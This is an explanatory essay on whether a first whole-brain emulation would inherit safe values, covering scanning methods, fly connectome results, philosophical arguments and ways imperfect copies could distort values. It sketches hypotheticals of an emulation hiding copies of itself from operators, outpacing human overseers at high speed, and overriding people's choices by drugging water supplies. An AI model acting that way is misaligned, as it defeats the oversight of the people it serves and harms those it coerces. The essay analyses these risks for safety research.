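# Would the First Whole-Brain Emulation Have Safe Values? Choosing the Subject, Checking the Scan and Testing in Stages

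## What a brain emulation is and what it means for its values to be safe

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into a computer program. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. The model would then think, remember and act as that person would. People informally call the procedure uploading, and sometimes call the resulting program an upload or an em. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other animal.

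A working emulation would be an artificial mind that starts with the values of the subject, the person whose brain was scanned, because it would copy the brain that holds them. This claim, called value inheritance, implies that an emulation would not have to acquire its values through training. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related motive for the field, the hope that AI systems built like human brains might be easier to align with human values. But an emulation would also be a person whom somebody could duplicate, restart and run at many times normal speed, and nobody has ever had to decide whether to trust such a person.

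### Scanning, interpreting and running

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is the roadmap that later technical work still builds on. It came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and divides the task of emulating a brain into three capabilities.

The first is scanning. A laboratory preserves the brain chemically, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick and images each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The workshop's participants thought a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough. With present methods, scanning happens after death and destroys the brain, so nobody could ask the copy and the living subject the same question.

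Software then has to trace every neuron through the images from slice to slice, find the synapses (the contacts through which one neuron affects another), sort the cells into types and estimate the numbers a model needs, such as how strongly a signal at a given synapse affects the receiving cell.

A computer then runs the model by storing the state of every neuron and repeatedly calculating the next state from the current one, using rules for how each kind of component behaves. The program also needs a simulated body or a robot to provide sensory input and carry out its actions.

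Emulating a brain does not require anyone to understand how it produces a personality. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders need only an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change, and that the right behaviour should then follow. The drawback for values is that a team could have a working emulation of someone without knowing which features of it make that person honest.

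The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering to what the system does. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put that level between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. If no such level exists, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

### Copying a brain and imitating its behaviour

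Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

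The distinction between copying a person's brain mechanism and imitating their behavior matters more for values than for style, because a first emulation's values would matter most in situations its subject never faced. An imitation would have no record of the subject's behavior in those situations to learn from, but a copy of the mechanism would give us at least a reason to expect the subject's own response.

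Neuroscientists are pursuing both routes. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a project that would train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. A model that learns to predict recordings is a simulation in the roadmap's sense, however good its predictions become, unless something constrains its inner workings.

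Even a genuine emulation might not be of any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual one, whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other and which keeps most of that person's memories and skills. An emulation must be of the individual kind to inherit its subject's values, but this definition doesn't require it to keep all of them. A program could keep most of a woman's memories and skills, resemble her more than it resembles anyone else, and still have lost some of her patience or scruples. Fidelity must therefore mean something stricter, namely how closely the emulation matches the subject in the respects that determine behaviour, memory and values.

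Even a high-fidelity emulation would soon depart from what the subject would have done, and two copies would depart from each other, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that each emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

### The state of the technique in 2026

Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, for a worm and a fly, but they have mapped almost none of the human brain's wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), compares five species.

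| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten data sets from different individuals | crawling and simple sensing in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | single circuits, such as control of the eyes |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | whole brain, with very simple neurons |
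| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | trial runs near human scale, without a real person's wiring |

Most of the recent progress has been on the fly. In September 2026 an international team published a reconstruction of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together contain 166,700 neurons. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing.

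In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. Every 15 milliseconds a model of the fly's brain received signals from the simulated senses, and the activity of a few hand-picked neurons determined which movement the fly would make. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then carried out the movement. The blog essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, also rejects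 the announcement and calls for agreed criteria of success.

Eon lists internal state, learning and hormonal change as largely missing from its fly model. These omissions deserve more attention than they have received during the dispute over the word "upload". In a living fly, hunger, arousal and mating state determine whether the same food smell attracts the fly or leaves it indifferent. A fly has nothing as rich as values, but these states are the closest it has to wants, and the model includes almost none of them.

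Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, compared measured wiring with shuffled wiring, which the Eon video did not do. They turned a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, used the parameters of an earlier published model without tuning them, and let the network steer a virtual body through nine arenas. Simulated flies with the measured wiring reached 95% of the odour sources. When the team shuffled which neurons connect to which, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the simulated flies reached 18%, so the behaviour here depends on the measured wiring.

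The failures in the same experiment show what a wiring map lacks. The escape signal reached the neuron that triggers a fast take-off but not the next motor neuron, because the map omits an electrical junction that helps carry the signal in a real fly. An odour activated 68% of the cells in one layer of the model's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the team had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its listed strength to reduce this. Two cells that quieten the learning centre in a real fly excited it in the model because software had misidentified their chemical transmitter. Minnick and colleagues did get one form of learning to work, in which the simulated fly came to avoid an odour it had previously approached.

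Errors like these come more from a shortage of data than of computing power. A digest of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies the need for more and better experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has recorded all the neurons of any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of the worm's neurons.

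More wiring maps will not make up for this, as Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*. A map shows that two neurons connect, but not how strong the connection is in effect or how readily each cell fires, and very different settings of those numbers can produce the same recorded activity. They want to train software to infer the numbers from detailed images of tissue, including its molecules. The training requires many samples with both measured activity and imaged structure, and no standard collection of such samples exists. Since whole-brain recording in humans is out of reach for the foreseeable future, the builders of a first human emulation would have to fill many gaps by inference.

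The digest forecasts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. It estimates that a human project is "about a decade or more" away and would cost $10 billion or more. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the survey, holds equity in Eon Systems and worked on its fly, which is a reason to read the optimistic dates with some care.

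### Copying, saving and speed

Sandberg and Bostrom left social consequences out of their workshop and discuss them in only a few lines. They write that copyable brains could have an immense economic effect, that back-up copies would become possible, and that an emulation might run at a different speed from the original. Each of these would change how much influence one person's character can have.

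Once an emulation exists, making another copy requires only the hardware to run it. A project could make ten thousand copies, all with the same memories up to the moment of copying. In an organisation of ten thousand ordinary people, a member with a vindictive streak works with colleagues who do not share it, but ten thousand copies of that member would all be vindictive about the same things.

Operators could save an emulation's complete state, let it run, and then reset it by restarting it from the saved state, so that it remembers nothing of the run. They could put the same person through the same morning a hundred times with a different temptation each time. But an emulation that gained control of its own files could also save copies of itself where the operators would not find them.

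Speed-up is the ratio of the time an emulation experiences, its subjective time, to the time that passes outside. The arithmetic is simple division:

outside time = subjective time ÷ speed-up

At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through a century in about 36.5 days. It would experience about five and a half years while its overseers were away for a weekend. If they met for an hour to discuss something it had done, it would have about six weeks to decide what to do next.

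Running an emulation faster takes more computation, which limits how suddenly this could happen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. Running the same software a thousand times faster would take 10^22 operations a second. The roadmap also warns that the earliest emulations may need more fine detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know what can safely be left out. The first emulation might well run at human speed or slower. A project with enough spare computing power could run either one emulation at 1,000 times human speed or roughly a thousand copies at normal speed.

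### One project, one subject

In the simplest case, one project scans one subject and produces the first working human emulation. The project owns the hardware and decides how many copies run and how fast. No other emulation exists that could compete with this one, notice that something is wrong with it or resist it.

The cost of mapping a human brain gives some support to that picture. Recent zebrafish work cost roughly $100 per mapped neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Even at $1 per neuron, which the survey team projects for around 2030, it would cost $86 billion. Few organisations could attempt it, though a second could follow quickly once the first had shown how, and a thief could avoid the mapping cost by copying the files.

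In a world of many emulations, copied from many people and run by rival firms and governments, the values of any single emulation would matter less, because others could check it and because laws and habits would have had time to form. It would matter more what kinds of people employers chose to copy in large numbers. With a single project, far more depends on one person's character, but the project also has more freedom to be careful. It can spend years choosing the subject, and it can run the emulation slowly. How much that person's character would matter to everyone else also depends on whether more capable AI systems already exist by then.

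### Four questions about values

Value safety means that an emulation's values, as it acts on them with the power it has, do not lead to catastrophe for others. Even a vain or bad-tempered emulation could meet this standard, but whether it does depends partly on how much power it has. The same mind might be safe as a single program running at human speed with no outside contact, but unsafe as a hundred thousand fast copies in charge of their own data centre.

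Whether an emulation has this property depends on four things:

- Were the subject's values benign?
- Did the copy preserve them?
- Do they stay the same while the emulation runs?
- Do they remain safe with far more power than the subject ever had?

These questions can have different answers. A flawless copy of a cruel man would be cruel. A poor scan of a kind woman could produce a program with her memories but without her restraint. A good copy of her might start out with her character but grow more callous over two subjective centuries of work, which would take 73 days at 1,000 times human speed. Or the copy might keep her values and still do great harm, because a conviction that was harmless when she was a private citizen becomes dangerous once no one can refuse her.

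The evidence differs as well. A long record of decent conduct shows something about what the subject was like, but not whether the scan worked. If her family could not tell the emulation from the woman they knew, that would be some evidence of good copying, but hardly any about her values after two hundred years. Neuroscience so far offers little help even with judging the copying. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their survey and report that the field has no standard way to evaluate an emulation of any kind.

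If a project were 90% confident of a yes to each of the four questions, given a yes to the ones before, its confidence in all four together would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Avoiding harm does not strictly require four yeses, since a malicious emulation with no power harms nobody and a copying error could by luck make someone gentler. A project could keep an emulation from having power, at least for a while, but it could not ensure that a copying error would be beneficial.

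## Would a faithful copy of a person have benign values?

Assume for now that the copying works perfectly. The scan misses nothing that matters, the model of every cell is right, and the finished program would respond to any situation as the subject would have. There is then a simple argument that a good person's emulation would be good too:

1. A person's brain holds that person's values.
2. A faithful copy of the brain has the same dispositions: in the same situation it would judge, want and act as the original would.
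3. The subject's values are benign.
4. Therefore the emulation's values are benign.

Together, the claims about the brain and its dispositions imply that a copy would inherit the person's values, and they are fairly plausible if the copy is perfect. Most of the difficulty is in showing that those values would be benign.

### Copying the dispositions

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) calls a perfect upload a "functional isomorph" of the original brain. For each neuron, and any other part of the brain that affects how it works, the program contains an element that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A signal from an artificial eye passes through stages corresponding to those in the brain and produces the corresponding action. Chalmers points out that such a copy is possible only if a computer can calculate what the brain's components do.

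Chalmers also imagines the change happening gradually, with tiny devices replacing neurons one at a time. Each device sends its neighbours the signals that the old neuron would have sent, so the person's behaviour does not change at any step, even when the last neuron has been replaced. Chalmers uses the story to argue that uploads would be conscious, but the argument that they would inherit a person's values needs only the part about behaviour. Someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious could still accept that an unconscious copy of a kind woman would do whatever she would have done.

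A sceptic might object that much of people's morality depends on the society around them. Few people today think it wrong to slaughter animals for food, but most would probably come to think so if it became illegal and taboo. On this view, a faithful copy would inherit both the values the subject held on the day of the scan and the subject's readiness to absorb others from new surroundings.

Indexical values, which refer to the person who has them, cause an odder problem. Chalmers considers a man, Dave, whose brain survives the scan, so that there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. But if Dave cares mainly about what is his, DigiDave will want the same house and friends for himself rather than for BioDave, and the two will be in conflict because their dispositions are identical.

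If the scan destroys the brain, no original would be left to quarrel with, but two copies could still quarrel with each other. Copies of a woman who mainly wants nobody to starve would have much less to fight about, since none of them would mind which one achieved it. So copies with the same values can agree or compete, depending on how much the subject's values concern the subject personally.

### Human values compared with those of an AI

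The usual argument for emulation is that we know what people are like; hardly anyone bases the case on people being reliably good. In a passage from his 2014 book, reproduced in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), Nick Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem about as different as two people can be, yet among all possible minds they are practically clones. An AI built from scratch might fall anywhere in that wider range and value nothing except paperclips. An emulation would at least be more likely to have human-like motivations, which Bostrom says "might or might not be reassuring", depending on one's view of human nature.

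Around 2010, people who worried about AI debated whether to pursue emulation first as a hedge, and those in favour gave several further arguments. We already know a lot about how humans behave and what they can do. An AI can work even if its builders skimp on safety, whereas an emulation that works at all would probably have motives fairly close to its subject's. (Whether this holds when the copying is imperfect is a separate question.) The brain is also so tangled that an emulation might struggle to improve itself quickly, which would leave time to notice a mistake. Finally, the public can grasp the danger of uploading a psychopath more easily than the danger of a badly specified AI.

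Bostrom is less enthusiastic about emulation in chapter 14 of his book. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he grants that we may understand the performance of emulations better than that of AI. But he replies that we know much less about how modified emulations would behave, and that engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. He also grants that emulations might inherit human values, but objects that this might require a more exact copy than useful work would, and that humans are often not that nice, so it is unclear that human nature is a desirable template. Overall, he thinks emulation probably lowers the risk from the first arrival of machine intelligence. A second transition, to AI, would probably follow, and he is unsure whether the two together would be safer than going straight to AI.

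Bostrom made this comparison before developers trained AI systems on enormous amounts of human text. Today's language models start out much closer to human concerns than a paperclip maximiser would, so emulation has less of an advantage on this point than it seemed to have in 2014. It still has some advantage, because a language model imitates people without copying the mechanism behind their choices.

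Human values may still be an unsafe template. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that undermines them. If people favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors have children, their feeling that the group deserves more is poor evidence that it does, and a faithful emulation would have the same feeling.

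One member of the reading group proposed elephants as a gentler model, because they are intelligent and neither hunt nor make war. Another answered that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. The exchange settles little, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether an animal is peaceful by nature or has just had no occasion for war.

Humanity's record describes averages and large groups, but a project would copy one individual. Some individuals are much kinder than average, but critics of emulation point out that perfect copies of others would be among the most dangerous things anyone could build. Some preachers have taken visible pleasure in the thought of hell, and a person who shared that pleasure and had enough computing power could build a hell and put people in it. An AI indifferent to human beings might kill them all for their atoms, but it would have no interest in making them suffer.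 Emulation makes a mind with wholly alien goals less likely, but it introduces the possibility of one that wants others to suffer.

Supporters reply that a project should copy many people, more than ten and perhaps a thousand. If a few turn out to be monsters, the rest can band together and restrain them, as people do now. This is a reasonable answer if there are many emulations with roughly equal power. It doesn't work for a project with a single subject, because if that person is a sadist, all the copies will be too.

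### Upload sufficiency and upload necessity

Some advocates now state the optimistic case more exactly, with a pair of claims that each come in a weak and a strong form.

- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: near-perfect alignment between an emulation and its original is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts as an agent for what the original wanted before the upload.
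- Weak upload necessity: for a typical person, it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with that person unless the agent has an emulation of them at its core.
- Strong upload necessity: no perfectly aligned successor is possible except an emulation.

The argument for sufficiency is that a faster copy of you would be more capable than you and share your concerns, so a stronger agent can be aligned with a weaker one. Your copy might turn on you if you forced it to work without reward, or if somebody tortured it or ran it in isolation until it went mad. But most people feel some attachment to who they were ten years ago and would not want that earlier self killed. On this account, a copy with power over everything would protect its original and try to make the original's life better. Advocates are confident that alignment is possible, but they expect an all-powerful copy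 to be this benevolent only if it is a copy of someone with enough feeling for their original.

Upload sufficiency concerns only the relationship between an emulation and the person it came from. An emulation that lovingly protected its original and enslaved everybody else would satisfy the weak form, and a perfect agent for a tyrant's wishes would satisfy the strong form. Advocates mostly accept this, since they want each person to have an agent aligned with that person and doubt that general "human values" exist to align with. For a project with one subject, though, sufficiency is a version of value inheritance and gives no support to the claim that the subject's values are benign. If the scan has destroyed the subject's brain, the emulation has no living original to be kind to and is left with only the original's wishes.

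Whether emulation is necessary matters more for deciding what to do. If nothing else can produce a powerful agent that shares a person's values, emulation might be worth its risks. The case for necessity is that a person's values may be about as complicated as her mind, in which case the only way to find out what she would want in a new situation is to run her mind. Anyone or anything that learned her wishes well enough to act on them in any situation would have had to build a copy of her.

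The advocates discuss some obvious counterexamples. Parents care about their children, friends care about each other, and a committed altruist may share most aims with another altruist, all without being copies. The advocates answer that parents create much of the agreement by shaping their children, that close friends carry detailed models of each other in their heads, and that two altruists would probably still build slightly different ideal worlds. They acknowledge that they have no proof. Even if these answers are right, value safety requires much less than perfect alignment. Your neighbour's ideal world surely differs from yours, yet you are safe living next door to her. Ordinary goodwill between people who are not copies of each other is usually enough to avoid catastrophe.

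### The circumstances that keep conduct good

A neighbour is safe partly because of her values. The law, her need for other people and perhaps her mortality also help make her safe.

Ruth, an invented example, has owned the only pharmacy in a small town for thirty years, and the town is rightly fond of her. She delivers medicine in snowstorms and has never overcharged anyone. She knows which customers have stopped taking their tablets, and it upsets her. She is sure she knows better than they do, and she is right about the tablets. She phones them, scolds them and brings them soup, then goes home because there is nothing more she can do.

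Ruth would make people take their tablets if she could, but she has never had the chance. The law prevents her, since she would lose her licence and might go to prison if she put the drug in the soup. She also depends on customers who can drive to the next town and an assistant who can resign. At sixty-four, she will have to sell the shop before long, and she has got used to the idea that the town must manage without her.

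Now suppose Ruth is copied perfectly, and the emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, in as many copies as it likes, with control of a country's medical supplies. No inspector can keep up with it. Its staff are all copies of Ruth, and none of them resigns. Because it has back-ups, it doesn't need to think about a successor. It works out the doses carefully and puts the drugs in the water because it loves these people. When they protest, it is hurt, and it treats them as Ruth would treat a confused patient who is refusing help. Its values are still the ones Ruth had in the shop. Power can also corrupt people, but that is a separate danger, and the emulation could do all this without being corrupted.

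The inheritance argument goes wrong here even though the copying was flawless. The emulation inherited Ruth's wish to overrule people as well as her kindness. Her values were benign in her town, but the conclusion follows only if they are also benign in the emulation's circumstances, and her thirty years of decent conduct are little evidence of that.

Changed circumstances can also improve someone. A man who steals because he is poor would have no reason to steal as a comfortably housed emulation. Someone who grasps at things because time is short might become patient with centuries ahead. The first emulation also wouldn't escape Ruth's constraints simply by being an emulation, because a project that owns the hardware and can stop the program at any moment makes it more dependent than any living adult. It would lose those constraints only as it gained control over its own hardware, copies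 and back-ups, so a project could to some extent preserve or replace the circumstances that made a subject harmless.

### Meaning well and being wrong

A careful interviewer might have spotted Ruth's fault. Another objection applies to people who have no such fault, sincerely want to do good and would never force a tablet on anyone. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raised it in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) and *Morality is Scary* (2021), two posts that the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page collects.

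The earlier post starts from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. They can fail badly in situations unlike those they learned from, and an adversary can construct inputs that look ordinary but produce absurd outputs. Dai sees no reason to think human values are different, since a person's sense of right and wrong also developed over a limited range of situations. If people gain great power quickly or end up somewhere very strange, their values may stop applying or give essentially random answers. They may also meet arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai was thinking of AI systems that expose the people they serve to such situations and arguments, sometimes while honestly trying to help. An emulation with great power could do this to itself, since it would both create the new situations and judge them.

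*Morality is Scary* is about where moral convictions come from. Dai has since said that morality is in large part a status game, and that people avoid saying so because talking about status lowers their own. In such a game, a community happens to settle on some virtue, people compete to show more of it than their neighbours, and the virtue is taken to extremes. In imperial China, the duty to honour one's parents went so far that people won admiration for cutting flesh from their own bodies to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. To those taking part, this presumably felt like moral progress. A faithful copy of one of them would have been sincere, selfless and ready to remake the world around that duty.

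Dai fears that such a mind might use the resources of whole stars or galaxies to do something terrible that it believes is good, or use them for something harmless but trivial and so waste nearly everything the future could have contained.

Advocates of uploading don't worry much about waste. They would accept losing 10 or 20% of the future's potential value if the alternative is extinction, and they doubt that correct values exist. The second reply depends on a disputed question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. Suppose there are no facts about what everybody should value, but there are facts about how to turn a muddle of emotions, drives and circular preferences into a consistent set of aims. Then a person could get that wrong through lack of ability or interest, and so could the person's emulation. Suppose instead that there are no such facts either, and that a person's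 real values are whatever the person would settle on after enough thought. Then letting the person do that thinking is perhaps the only way to find out. Dai advises against relying entirely on either view, because philosophers disagree widely about metaethics and show no sign of reaching agreement. That seems prudent to me. The fear of active ruin applies on both views, since other people would suffer the results either way.

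Other critics of Dai think human reasoning may cope with further novelty, since it has coped with cities, money and medicine, none of which existed when the species evolved. Dai answers that reasoning often goes wrong for long stretches before it comes right, if it ever does. A different criticism is that elaborate moral reasoning is itself the hazard and gut feeling is the safeguard. A man whose theory of society implies he should kill a whole class of people may still find that he cannot bear to do it. Instinct and argument can both fail, sometimes together. A faithful copy would at least keep both, with whatever ability the subject had to notice when they disagree.

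The most practical reply is that a well-meaning emulation could postpone its largest decisions, such as what to do with the galaxies. In the meantime, it could prevent imminent disasters, keep every other option open, and think. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill defends a similar policy for humanity, which he calls "viatopia". Humanity would aim for a good way station from which people can go on to find a better future, rather than for utopia directly.

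In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai guesses from the pace of comparable fields that solving metaphilosophy, the question of how to do philosophy properly, may take at least several decades. The wait could be short for an emulation, because at 1,000 times human speed, fifty years of thought would take about 18 days of outside time.

But speed helps only if philosophers have lacked time. In the same collection of excerpts, Bostrom speculates that progress on philosophy's oldest problems has been slow because the human brain is poorly suited to the work, and he compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, a faithful copy would have the same handicap for all fifty years. It could ask other copies of itself to check its reasoning, but they would tend to miss what it missed. It would do better to consult other people, though at that speed it would have to wait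 a long time for their answers.

A kind person would also find it hard to wait, because people die every day of diseases that a fast and capable emulation might cure. The sensible course is to treat the diseases now but avoid decisions about the future that nobody can later undo. But someone has to judge which decisions those are, and a person with a strong moral conviction may not see that a decision is irreversible.

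The emulation would also have to inherit a willingness to wait. Most people show little interest in examining the foundations of their values, and a faithful copy of such a person would show no more. Dai regards uploading carefully chosen people as somewhat acceptable, though much more frightening than a long pause in AI development. Philosophical competence would be one criterion for choosing them. An emulation would have a reason to use its 18 days if its subject had often put off decisions for fear of being wrong, but if the subject had never done so, it might settle the matter on the first day.

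## Emulations that work but do not copy the person faithfully

The first working emulation of a human being will probably be imperfect. Its builders would call it a success if it spoke coherently and did useful work, and it might do both even with much of the person missing. In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom predicted that a cruder technique would arrive before a perfect one and would produce "a distorted human-ish mind". An early argument for emulation held that a copy that works at all would probably have motives close to its subject's, but this is easier to believe of a perfect copy than of an imperfect one.

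Brain injuries and drugs give some reason to think that a person's abilities would survive inaccurate copying better than their character. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, djbinder separates the brain's forward dynamics, which are how neurons respond to signals from one moment to the next, from its update rules. These rules govern how neurons and their connections change over hours, days and weeks, which is how people learn. The forward dynamics look robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, but the update rules look delicate, since antidepressants change how people process emotion and a tiny inherited difference in one enzyme affects how someone thinks. On this basis, djbinder argues that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would resemble its subject after long use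 of a drug, coherent and recognisable but with altered emotions and personality, or, with worse luck, would be "effectively drunk or insane".

A small error in an emulation need not ruin the person's values. Antidepressants alter brain chemistry, and millions of people take them without becoming cruel. But a drug changes a few things in a brain that otherwise works normally, and a doctor can stop the treatment. An early emulation would have many errors at once, which might put it into states that no living brain can enter, and nobody knows what a person would be like in those states.

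### What a scan can leave out

Several of the likely errors come up in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue about a plan by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to upload people before 2040. Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both took part.

Davidad begins with the usual argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster, too fast for a chemical to drift much further than the narrow gap at a synapse. All other fast signalling must be electrical, and in living tissue voltages exist only across membranes. Thinking must therefore happen in membranes and synapses. Many people conclude that a map of the shapes and connections of these structures would be enough to emulate a brain.

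Davidad thinks this last step is a mistake, because much of what a cell does depends on proteins in its membrane. Some are receptors, which turn an arriving chemical into an electrical signal. He expects at least dozens of kinds to matter, since some excite a cell, others quieten it, and they act at different speeds. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but not which kinds of receptor it has. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of cell, each recognisable by its shape. Davidad doubts this would help enough, because he thinks a lot of what people remember depends on the relative numbers of receptors at particular synapses. He gave about a 70% chance that these proteins would block the plan.

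If a scan misses the receptors, software could give each synapse the average properties for its type. The emulation might be competent, but averaging would be especially bad for preserving the subject's values. A project would presumably choose her for being unusually patient or honest, and averaging would make the emulation more ordinary in those traits.

Measuring the receptors is possible but expensive. Microscopists can swell tissue with a gel until its synapses are visible under a light microscope, then attach glowing tags to chosen proteins. A brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, swollen 11 times in each direction, would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. Davidad calculated that scanning this volume in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-rays from particle accelerators might scan the brain for $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few proteins.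 The cheaper scan would be enough if the shape of a synapse predicted its receptors. Researchers would have to test this by measuring receptors in samples from every area of the brain, and a team short of money would be tempted to assume it was true instead.

The estimated price has since fallen, and the 2026 memo puts the gel method at about $4 billion, provided engineers can combine the best sample preparation with much faster optics. But each round of tagging picks out only four to six proteins and adds to the cost, so a project could still save money by measuring fewer proteins.

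The brain also contains glia, cells that support neurons and influence their signals. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that earlier speakers had overlooked glia, although they make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. He added that nobody has good computational models of what they do. Davidad thought there was a 30% chance that glia would be a serious obstacle. Sandberg suspected that they do a lot of computation, but slowly. If so, an emulation without glia might go wrong over several hours in ways that a short conversation would not reveal.

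Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, collected further cases in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). People who eat something and feel sick a few hours later often come to dislike the food. This is partly because of two chemical changes that begin in certain neurons 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A scientist who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would be baffled by the data. Some receptors also set off chains of reactions inside a cell that can alter almost anything about it, including which genes are active, over almost any length of time.

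A wiring map can also miss chemical signals between neurons. While a mother suckles her young, the neurons that make the hormone oxytocin fire together in bursts every few minutes. No synapses or electrical junctions link these cells, so a wiring map would not show what synchronises them. Researchers took about twenty years to build a model that reproduced the bursts. In their model, the cells release chemicals from the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals drift through the surrounding tissue. Oxytocin also helps mothers and young form attachments in many mammals, so leaving out such signals could weaken a human emulation's affection for other people.

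The oxytocin researchers at least knew what they were trying to reproduce and could see when a model failed. Byrnes thinks the work would be much harder for researchers who did not know what a given circuit was for, because they could not tell whether a missing detail mattered. This is a particular problem for values, because the builders would notice if an emulation could not speak but might not notice if it had stopped feeling uneasy about lying.

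Byrnes also gives a reason to expect copying errors to affect values more than intelligence. In a reply to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), he describes the cortex as one large learning system with a fairly uniform design. He thinks innate drives, including whatever makes compassion possible, come from a separate "Steering Subsystem". It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with a peculiar job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at the present pace.

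If Byrnes is right, a team that understood one patch of cortex could reuse much of its work elsewhere in the cortex, but it would have to get each drive right separately. It could end up with a clever copy whose sympathy was defective. Recordings of living neurons would not help much, since the highest-resolution methods reach only about a millimetre below the brain's surface, and many of the groups of neurons behind the drives lie deep in the brain. However, his division of the brain is a working theory, and the drives could be easier to copy than he expects.

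### A mind without new memories or a real body

Most brain models leave out synaptic plasticity, the changes in synapses through which people learn and remember. A human emulation built the same way would resemble the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. Davidad has said that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably have this problem.

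Opinions differ on how much such a mind could do. Some readers of the dialogue thought that a copy of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, scanned just before the exam, might still do well on it, since most of the learning had happened during months of practice. But the copy could not master a new subject or build one discovery on another, as a working scientist does.

An emulation that cannot learn is in one respect the safest kind of failure, because it cannot gradually become callous. But it also could not learn from a mistake or remember a promise, and somebody could tell it the same lie every morning. It would know about its situation only what its operators chose to write in its notes.

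Operators might try to get around the limit by dividing a large job among thousands of copies that each worked for a short time. A copy of a decent accountant that only adds up one column cannot know whether the books belong to a hospital or a gang. So each copy could keep the subject's values while the group did something the subject would have refused to do.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that copies accurate for only 30 seconds could achieve much this way, because they could not judge one another's work well enough. Benson-Tilsen was also sceptical that teams of copies accurate for two minutes or half an hour could solve the world's most urgent problems within five years, but thought five or ten hours just about plausible and a month probably enough. These are guesses, but they suggest that a copy could become powerful long before anyone had shown that it stayed the same person for a year.

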